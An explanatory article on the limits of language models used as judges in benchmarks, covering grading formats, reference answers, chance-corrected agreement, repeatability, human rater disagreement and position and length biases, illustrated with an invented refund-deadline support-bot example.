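# The limits of language models as judges in benchmarks, and the gap between benchmark scores and performance in use

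## How a language model grades another model's output

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a way to score the answers. On many benchmarks, one model now answers and a second language model, called the judge, reads the answer and grades it. Companies that build products on language models also use judges to test new versions of a chatbot or coding assistant before customers see them. Each grade, or verdict, may be a pass or fail, a number, or a choice between two answers. A leaderboard score can be just the average of a few hundred verdicts.

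A benchmark score assigned by a language model raises two questions: whether the judge graded correctly, and whether a good score predicts that the tool will serve its users. Even when the grading is flawless, the score can mislead about how well the tool will serve them. A judge with known biases can still rank two systems correctly.

### Why programs and human graders fall short

A program can grade many outputs without a judge, by comparing a number with the correct one or running code against tests. Open-ended tasks are harder to grade this way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines them as tasks with many possible correct responses.

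In an invented example, a shop accepts refund requests for 30 days after delivery. A customer ordered headphones on 1 March, received them on 6 March, and asks the shop's support bot for the last day to request a refund. The right answer is 5 April. A program that searches the reply for "5 April" will reject "April 5th" and accept "5 April is too late". Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. They also fail here, because the wrong answer "Your last day to request a refund is 31 March" shares eight of its ten words with the correct sentence. Programs can still do some of the grading. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the examples of comparing numbers within a tolerance and checking whether a cited passage contains the evidence claimed for it. But these checks can't determine whether the bot explained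 the rule clearly.

Human grading is slow. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND had administrative assistants grade 47 school essays, which took about five hours. At that pace, grading 1,000 answers from each of ten models would take more than a thousand hours. The researchers estimated that their best judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, took less than a thousandth of the time and money that the human graders did, or less than a four-hundredth of the money if the humans had been paid crowd-work rates. The estimate is rough because each task had only three human graders. GPT-4.1 was also at least as accurate as these graders, who were not experts, on the two tasks where the study compared them. The study measured accuracy against expert grades, so it gives no reason to think the judge could replace experts.

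Cheap grading also changes how people design tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises developers to prefer many questions with slightly weaker automated grading over a few graded carefully by hand.

### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its present name and much of its standing. They began by arguing that existing benchmarks missed what people liked about chatbots. LLaMA-13B, a base language model, scored 47.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations, scored only slightly higher, at 52.1%, although people found the two very different to talk to.

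MT-Bench consists of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, from writing to maths, each with a follow-up question. OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the answers on a ten-point scale. LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 and Vicuna-13B averaged 6.39.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested whether GPT-4's grades could be trusted by comparing its choices between pairs of answers from six models with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of first-turn votes, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. The often-repeated claim that judges reach "over 80% agreement" with people comes from this study.

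The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and humans excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which together made up roughly a third of the votes. With those votes included, GPT-4 agreed with a human 66% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement also depended on how closely matched the models were. The six models ranged from GPT-4 itself down to LLaMA-13B, and agreement was nearer 70% for closely matched pairs and approached 100% for very unequal ones. Choosing between two good models today is like judging the closely matched pairs, though today's judges are much stronger than GPT-4.

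### One grading call

In the headphones example, suppose the bot replies: "Thanks for getting in touch! You have 30 days from purchase, so your last day to request a refund is 31 March. Open your order and choose Return Item to begin." This is wrong because the 30 days run from delivery, although the reply is friendly and complete and its arithmetic is correct.

A grading call is one request to the judge, which sees only the text in that request. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), divides the request into four inputs: the type of grading, the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, a reference answer (a known good answer for comparison). The MT-Bench prompt for grading a single answer is typical. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and write a short explanation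 followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format. The customer's question and the bot's reply come after these instructions.

The judge then generates text, as it would for any other request. For the bot's reply, it might write two sentences praising the clear date and the instructions, then give a rating of 8. An ordinary program extracts the 8 and stores it. The explanation is useful to anyone who later wants to know why the reply got an 8, but it usually plays no part in the score.

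This call did not include the shop's refund policy, so the judge could not detect that 31 March was wrong. An 8 is a reasonable grade for the information it received.

### Three formats, with and without a reference answer

The 8 came from direct scoring, in which the judge grades one answer on a numerical scale. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In the headphones example, the judge would compare the first bot's reply with that of a second bot, which replies only "5 April." In the third format, the judge uses a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The rubric here has four yes-or-no items: the reply gives the correct last day, counts from the correct starting date, explains how to make the request, and is polite.

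The table shows invented but plausible verdicts in each format. The reference answer is "5 April, which is 30 days after delivery on 6 March."

| Format | What the judge grades | Without the reference answer | With the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | The bot's reply | 8 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |
| Pairwise comparison | The bot's reply and the curt rival | The bot wins | The rival wins |
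| Yes-or-no rubric | The bot's reply, item by item | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The reference answer changes every row. A rubric can also contain the reference. If its first item is "gives 5 April as the last day", the judge needs no separate answer to compare with, because the person who wrote the rubric has already done the hard work of finding the correct date.

Pairwise comparison works well for judging subtle differences, but it needs a second answer, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six models to 1,770 for sixty. With direct scoring, the amount of grading grows only in proportion to the number of models. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes.

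Scoring answers individually and comparing them in pairs don't always give the same ordering. Li and colleagues note that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then fail to prefer the first when it sees them side by side. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade open-text legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys' pairwise choices recovered the order of the quality levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. A GPT-5.4 judge also followed the attorneys' orderings better when it compared pairs. But the review also cites a test on US law exams in which a pairwise judge given the rubric only matched ordinary rubric grading, so the advantage of pairwise comparison may depend on what the judge is given.

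Yes-or-no rubrics became common later than the other two. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites benchmarks for instruction following, research replication and medical chat as examples of their use. These rubrics are attractive because each question can have its own criteria and a failed item shows what went wrong. It is less clear whether splitting a rubric into separate items makes grading more accurate. Dev and colleagues compared one call containing the whole rubric with a separate call for each item and found no consistent advantage either way, though smaller judges tended to do better with separate calls on biology questions.

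The evidence that reference answers help is stronger, with conditions. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, in both answer orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was grading misled it. When they had GPT-4 first solve each problem in a separate call, then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

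In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 judges on less clear-cut tasks, such as following instructions and summarising, using pairs of answers that people had already compared. With a plain prompt, the judges picked the humans' choice 72.3% of the time. Adding a reference answer from a stronger model, with little guidance on using it, raised that only to 74.0%. With instructions on how to use the reference, such as checking facts against it and marking down material that went beyond it, the judges reached 79.1%.

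A judge can also disregard the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and checked whether judges still graded by the reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. That is no better than guessing, since half of the candidate answers matched the reference. When the replacement was a plausible wrong answer, accuracy fell to 77.1%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed in either case. A shop with an unusual refund window is closer to the plausible case, so it has some reason to check that its judge grades by the shop's policy and not by what shops usually do.

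### From verdicts to a benchmark score

With direct scoring, the benchmark score is normally the mean of the ratings. MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each, so a model's score is the mean of 160 ratings.

Some schemes first average the grades within a question. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a metric in which the judge compares an answer with the reference twice, swapping the order of the two texts. Each time, the judge returns 0 for no alignment, 2 for partial alignment or 4 for exact alignment. The metric divides each grade by 4 and takes the mean, which gives a score between 0 and 1. An answer graded 2 and then 0 would score (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25.

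The win rate calculated from pairwise verdicts depends on how ties are counted. Suppose the bot wins 110 of 200 comparisons, loses 60 and ties 30. Its win rate is 110 / 170, or about 65%, if ties are left out, and 62.5% if each tie counts as half a win.

Rubrics leave the most room for choice in scoring. The bot's reply passed two of four items, but a customer who trusted it would give up on 1 April with four days left. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the usual options: weight the checks and require the total to reach a threshold, require every check to pass, or combine the two. If every check must pass, the reply fails, which seems right for a question about a deadline.

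### From a score to a claim about a released tool

This grading happens on an offline benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers score before release and away from real users. A shop wants to know about operational performance, which is how well the released bot does the work its customers need, in their conditions. Customers may write in a hurry, leave out the delivery date, or ask about two orders at once.

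Checking a judge's grades also requires a ground truth, the grade that counts as correct. It can come from a known answer (5 April), from a program that inspects the result (a refund record now exists in the shop's database), or from experts. For open-ended work it usually comes from people, and it matters which people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not rating at random, but the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did.

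Inferring from the judge's high score that the bot works well for customers requires four premises.

1. **The judge's verdicts track expert verdicts.** If the shop's experienced support staff graded the same replies, they would pass and fail largely the same ones.

2. **Expert verdicts track what users need.** The replies that staff pass are the ones that get a customer the right outcome, such as a refund request sent in time.

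3. **The test tasks resemble real use.** The benchmark's questions have the same mix, difficulty and untidiness as the ones customers send. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the term external validity for the broader requirement that results under test conditions carry over to real ones.

4. **The system tested is the system people use.** A support bot is a model plus its instructions, its access to order records and the software that connects them. The premise means that customers get that same combination, with the same model version and the same policy documents, as the one that earned the score.

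## Agreement, repeatability and accuracy are different tests of a judge

Researchers check in several ways whether a judge's verdicts track those of experts, and a judge can do well on one test and badly on another.

Suppose the shop runs a judge on 100 of its bot's replies without giving the judge the refund policy. The judge passes the reply with the wrong date, 31 March, every time it is run. Its repeatability on this reply is perfect because it always gives the same verdict, but that verdict is wrong. If the bot gets most dates right, the judge will still match the shop's staff on most of the 100 replies. Its agreement, the share of items on which its grade matches the ground truth, may therefore look good.

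Accuracy is agreement with the correct grade, so it differs from agreement with the staff whenever the staff make mistakes. Validity is broader and means that the score measures what the shop uses it to measure. If the staff and the judge both pass replies that customers misread, they agree perfectly, but the score is not a valid measure of whether customers get their refunds.

### Correcting agreement for chance

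Two graders who never read the replies will still agree some of the time. If each passes 80% of replies at random, both will pass 64% of them and both will fail 4%, so they will match on 68%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader gives each grade. A kappa of 0 means the graders match only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always match. The table shows how kappa changes as passes become more common while agreement stays at 85%.

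| Share that judge and human each pass | Chance agreement | Kappa at 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.53 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.17 |

For the middle row, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 / 0.32, or about 0.53. Kappa can be zero even at 85% agreement. If staff pass 85 of 100 replies, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 85% of the time but misses all 15 failures.

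Kappa changes with how common failures are in the sample, even if the judge is just as good at spotting them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend choosing a judge by the average of the share of bad outputs it catches and the share of good outputs it passes.

They give an example with 1,000 outputs, 83 of which break a safety rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable outputs. Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. Judge B has the higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%) and, calculated from the same counts, the higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38). Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

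The argument for Judge A is that it preserves more of the true difference when a team compares two models. If a share x of a model's outputs are violations, the judge will report a share equal to (catch rate × x) + (false alarm rate × (1 − x)). The reported difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by (catch rate − false alarm rate), which is 0.61 for Judge A and 0.49 for Judge B. A true difference of 10 points shows up as about 6 points with Judge A and 5 with Judge B. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. High agreement across many models doesn't guarantee that, because most of the errors may fall on one model's outputs. A team that has to investigate every alarm by hand might still prefer Judge B.

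### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges chose between pairs of answers from three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preferences.
- JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, in areas such as maths and coding.
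- RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, each with one answer labelled as chosen and the other as rejected.

Six of the 21 judges illustrate the main patterns. The repeatability and position bias figures here come from MT-Bench. The judge sees every pair of answers in both orders, and position bias is how far the first answer's win rate is from 0.5.

| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability | Position bias |
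|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

For each of the 21 judges, kappa on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 points below raw agreement (counting a kappa of 0.51 as 51 points). Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement.

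Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap between 85% agreement and the reported kappas, which are closer to 0.48. MT-Bench allows three verdicts: the first answer, the second answer or a tie. If all three were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The treatment of ties probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement with people fell from 85% to 66% once ties and inconsistent verdicts were counted. With chance at one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49. The 85% figure therefore overstates how well judges do on MT-Bench, and a good part of the overstatement comes from leaving out the hard cases.

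The average gap between percent agreement and kappa was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. When two labels are equally common, the gap equals the error rate, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, a gap of 15 points. The gap on RewardBench is therefore small in large part because the judges made fewer errors there, with agreement between 83% and 96%.

A judge's rank also depended heavily on the benchmark. In the study's table of ranks, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Llama's drop is 15 places, though the abstract gives the largest move as 14. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

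Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the judges score so similarly on MT-Bench. All 21 kappas there fall between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have almost identical kappas on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46), but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. The benchmarks also differ in what they test, since MT-Bench measures how well a judge predicts which answer people prefer and JudgeBench measures how well it finds the correct one. A team that chose its judge by MT-Bench would rate Llama 3.3 70B slightly above GPT-5.4.

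These results come from a single prompt and English text. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the reasoning that some models do before answering. A judge that reasons first could score differently, especially on maths and code.

### A judge can repeat the same mistake

Norman and colleagues measured repeatability by running each comparison three to five times at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. They scored the results with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two graders and ordered scales. Alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench.

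The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, also had the strongest position bias, at 0.192. A judge that chose one position about 69% of the time would show the same bias. Qwen's kappa on JudgeBench was the third lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, though Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency–bias paradox". A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, and so would one that overlooked the same forbidden action on every run.

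Poor repeatability is still a good reason to reject a judge, since a judge that gives conflicting verdicts on the same item must be wrong some of the time. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore tests a judge's consistency first and compares the judge with people only if it passes.

Estimates of how often judges contradict themselves vary widely. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found judges' scores "almost arbitrary in the worst case". By contrast, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports at least 95.5% agreement across five runs at temperature 0, for 12 models with three prompts each. Some smaller models, such as Gemma2 9B, were more consistent than GPT-4o.

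Verdicts are less repeatable when the answers are closely matched and the temperature is higher. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. This disagreement was concentrated in a minority of questions. The median rate was only 4% to 6%, but more than a quarter of the questions exceeded 20%, and one reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the disagreement may come from position bias rather than random noise.

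When the same judges scored each answer separately, the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10 on average, so the judges were often choosing between answers they rated almost equally.

Repeating the question helps with this kind of noise. Yagubyan calculated that a majority vote of 11 runs would match the 50-run majority 95% of the time, on average, and that the least stable questions needed 15 runs. These numbers are a rough guide, because the sample is small and both judges are old. Extra runs also show only what the judge usually answers, not whether it is right, so without the refund policy the majority of 50 runs would still pass 31 March as the answer.

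Noise on single items partly averages out over a whole benchmark. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, researchers had GPT-4o mini grade 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. The researchers advise reading the ranking as broad tiers.

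Repeat runs also provide a baseline for other tests. If a judge changes its verdict after someone rewords the prompt, it might have done so even with the original wording. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of 25 judges, therefore compares how consistent a judge's verdicts are across different wordings with how consistent they are when the same wording is repeated.

### A protocol for checking a judge

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks before anyone puts a judge to use:

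1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the system doesn't just return stored answers.
4. Test on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

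These checks require few resources and would have caught the problems with Qwen 3 8B. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and the last check would not apply to a judge with repeatability of 0.94, however strong its position bias. A bigger problem is that a judge can complete all five steps without grading any output from the product it is meant to assess. Because the rankings changed so much between three public benchmarks, the shop would also need its own staff to grade its bot's replies.

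Those grades cost money, especially when experts give them. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. But a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of agreement. With 100 graded replies and 85% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way.

The method chooses which items the experts should grade. Other language models first grade every item, which shows how often the judge agrees with them overall. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one where the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to that overall level. Experts grade only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error in estimates of the judge's agreement with humans by 18.7% compared with random selection, and it needed about a third fewer expert grades for the same precision. The method relies on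 the judge disagreeing with other models on roughly the same items where it disagrees with people, which may not hold if all the models make the same mistakes.

### When the human graders disagree

All of these figures treat the human grade as correct, but human graders often disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three sets of ratings from software engineering. One set covered 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to explain a change to code. Six people had rated how well each message described the change, and all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of them.

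Disagreement like this can make a judge look better than it is. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Beyond correlation*. If two people give an item different labels, a third label, even a random one, will match one of them or neither, so it can't agree with them less than they agree with each other.

The same pattern appears in real data. On MNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, Claude 3 Sonnet's overall agreement with the majority human label was 0.72, close to the 0.70 among the people themselves (both are Krippendorff's alpha). But the model reached only 0.83 on the items where all the people agreed. On the items that divided people most, it reached 0.37, while the people were at 0.04. The human figure for the unanimous items is 1.00 by definition, so comparing it with 0.83 is unfair to the model, but the model still missed answers on which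 no human grader had dissented.

Studies often measure a judge against the median of several people's ratings, then compare the result with how well individual people agree with each other. This favours the judge, because a median is steadier than any one person's rating. To make the comparison fairer, He and colleagues instead measured each person against the median of the others.

Much of one apparent advantage for GPT-4 disappeared when individual people were also compared with the median rating. On the 200 commit messages that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's ratings of how well the message gave the reason for the code change had an agreement of 0.63 with the median, while people's agreement with each other was only 0.40. A single person's agreement with the median of the others was 0.57, and the difference from GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

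Selecting the disputed items also distorts the comparison. The researchers selected those items because the human raters disagreed, so human agreement on them is bound to be low, whereas the judge's ratings played no part in the selection. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat the human graders by 0.43. He and colleagues then put a human in the judge's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed. The human judge also appeared to win, by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries.

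Across all items, humans had higher agreement than the models on all three datasets, although the difference was not statistically significant for ratings of code readability. For the content of Java summaries, a single person's agreement with the others was 0.84 and GPT-4-turbo's was 0.58. For the reasons given in commit messages, the figures were much closer, at 0.78 and 0.75. Newer judges were not consistently better. On the Java summaries, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.59 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.52. Two methods that combine several model-generated ratings matched the human level on code readability, where people agreed least.

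### Items with more than one defensible grade

Graders sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. The rival bot's reply to the headphones question was just "5 April." If asked whether that is polite, one member of staff might say yes because nothing in it is rude, another might say no because it has no greeting, and a third might think both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this last situation, where a single grader can see more than one grade as correct, rating indeterminacy.

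Most grading forms allow only one answer, even when the judge finds more than one reasonable. Suppose two judges both consider "yes" and "no" reasonable for the curt reply, but one tends to answer "yes" in such cases and the other "no". If the staff also tend to answer "yes", the first judge will agree with them more often, even though both judges see the reply the same way. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone aren't enough to determine which grades people thought reasonable, unless the instructions explain how to choose in such cases.

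One proposal is to ask graders to mark every grade they find reasonable, then compare the judge's sets of grades with the human sets. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to treat the unclear cases. A content filter, for example, might block anything that could reasonably count as toxic.

In tests with 11 grading tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement, the usual method, could give results up to 31% worse than choosing by their own. In a toxicity example from an earlier version of the study, which used eight models, the best judge, Mistral Small, ranked second from last by forced-choice agreement. The datasets didn't record which grades people had found reasonable, so they had to simulate that information under a range of assumptions. The experiments show that the usual method can choose a poor judge, but not how often it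 does so in practice.

The simplest fix is to write clearer instructions. The shop could add a "maybe" option and explain when to use it, or state that a correct answer without a greeting counts as polite. Guerdan and colleagues found that when forced-choice grades already exist, collecting both kinds of grade for about 100 items recovers most of the benefit.

### Where judges match people as well as people match each other

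If people disagree this much, it may be unfair to demand more of a judge than of another person. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue for this view in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. Thirteen language models and three human coders then applied the same written rules.

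All but one older, weaker model agreed with the human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. Crowdworkers did considerably worse. The models also tended to disagree, with people and with each other, on the texts that divided the human coders. When the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among people and between people and the more capable models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that many disagreements come from ambiguous texts or rules, and that the human label shouldn't automatically count as correct.

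This is good evidence for tasks of that kind. Each task had two possible labels and detailed written rules, and the graders could use only the text and the rules. The three human coders were the researchers, PhD students who were not specialists in all 14 subjects and deliberately looked nothing up. Matching them shows that a model can apply written rules as well as a careful reader can, but not that it can replace an expert who knows things the rules leave out.

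The defence is weaker for the software engineering results, where people rated qualities such as conciseness on five-point scales, which leave much more to individual judgement. He and colleagues also compared the judges with individual raters, much as Nakamura and colleagues did, and the people still had a statistically significant lead in eight of nine comparisons. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, found a similar pattern. Combined labels from several models matched the human consensus well for clearly defined categories and less well for satire.

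A judge could probably apply the shop's rule "gives 5 April as the last day" as well as the staff do, but "explains the policy clearly" is more doubtful. To find the doubtful cases, Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models grade everything, sending the items they disagree on to people, and using those items to improve the rules. This would probably pick out the curt "5 April." but miss the friendly reply with the wrong date if none of the models had the refund policy and all of them passed that reply.

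## How answer order, length and style change the verdict

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. For example, the judge might prefer the curt "5 April." to the bot's friendly reply when it reads "5 April." first, but prefer the friendly reply when the order is reversed. Length bias is a tendency to prefer longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Style bias is a tendency to prefer an answer for its presentation, such as headings, bold type or a list of sources.

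To test whether order, length or style affects the verdict, a tester changes one of them, keeps the content fixed, and counts how many verdicts change. For order, the tester swaps the two answers. For length, the tester expands an answer without adding information. For style, the tester shows the judge the same text as plain paragraphs and with headings and bullet points. Swapping is the most reliable way to keep the content fixed, because rewriting an answer can add or remove a fact by accident.

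### A worked order swap

Suppose a judge compares two bots, A and B, on 100 customer questions and sees each pair of replies in both orders.

| Verdict with A first | Verdict with A second | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40 | A wins |
| B | B | 20 | B wins |
| A | B | 30 | Tie (the judge chose the first reply twice) |
| B | A | 10 | Tie (the judge chose the second reply twice) |

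If the team had always shown A first, A would have won 70% of the comparisons. If it had always shown A second, A would have won 50%. The usual rule is to count a win only when both orders agree and to call everything else a tie. A then has 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties, which gives a win rate of 60% if a tie counts as half a win, or 67% if the team drops ties. The 60% is also the average of the win rates from the two orders.

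The judge reversed its verdict on 40% of the questions when the replies swapped places, yet the reply shown first won only 60% of all verdicts. If half of those reversals had favored the reply shown first and half the reply shown second, each position would have won half the verdicts and the judge would have shown no overall position bias. A team therefore needs to report both the reversal rate and the win rate of the reply shown first.

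If the judge can declare a tie, it may choose A in one order and a tie in the other. The strict rule counts this as a tie, while a looser rule would give A the win.

### Order effects since MT-Bench

GPT-4's reversals on MT-Bench in 2023 were not unusual. Other early studies, which Norman and colleagues review, found reversals in 25% to 50% of pairs.

Reversals are still common when the answers are close. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare similar-length summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when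 the article came before the pair and the second when it came after. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs under one layout, and the second summary in both orders for 26% under the other.

A judge's position bias on one task does little to predict its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to neutral in Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku judged each pair in both orders, and it chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these comparisons and whichever came first in only one.

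Some tests are too easy to reveal position bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, but the test showed them two identical answers and allowed a tie.

### Why studies disagree about length

GPT-4 also favoured longer answers over shorter ones of comparable quality. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts that this raised the win rates of wordy models. The bias affected AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline. In 2024 its developers added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate if both sets of answers were equally long.

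Recent estimates of length bias conflict. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of at most about 0.01 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges they tested. Soumik gave judges a base answer and an expanded version with no new facts. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer version 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 points more often. GPT-4o was roughly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version by 12 points. Norman and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B and found a correlation of 0.001.

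The two studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in much more than length, so a near-zero correlation could hide a length bias if the longer answers were often worse. Zarei and colleagues' first drafts could instead overstate the bias. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, but it may have deserved some of those wins for including more of the article. When the researchers made the models keep to a word limit, the longer summary won 57%.

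Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that collecting more ordinary comparisons can't resolve this. They use a standard model of pairwise verdicts:

log-odds that the first answer wins = (q₁ − q₂) + c(x₁ − x₂) + k

Here q is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the length bias and k is the position bias. Adding 0.5 to q for every elaborate answer and subtracting 0.5 from c leaves every prediction the same, so we can't tell from the verdicts whether the judge likes elaboration or the elaborate answers are better. In 48 sets of real verdicts, even 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c. Position bias doesn't have this problem, because the judge can be given the same pair in both orders. The equivalent for length is to write each answer in a terse and an elaborate version, so that quality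 cancels out.

A length correction based only on ordinary comparisons assumes that length and quality are unrelated. The correction does harm when that assumption is wrong. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, people also tended to rate longer summaries higher. Correcting for length there reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. On a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer was designed to look attractive, a correction fitted to human labels raised agreement with people from 58% to 86%.

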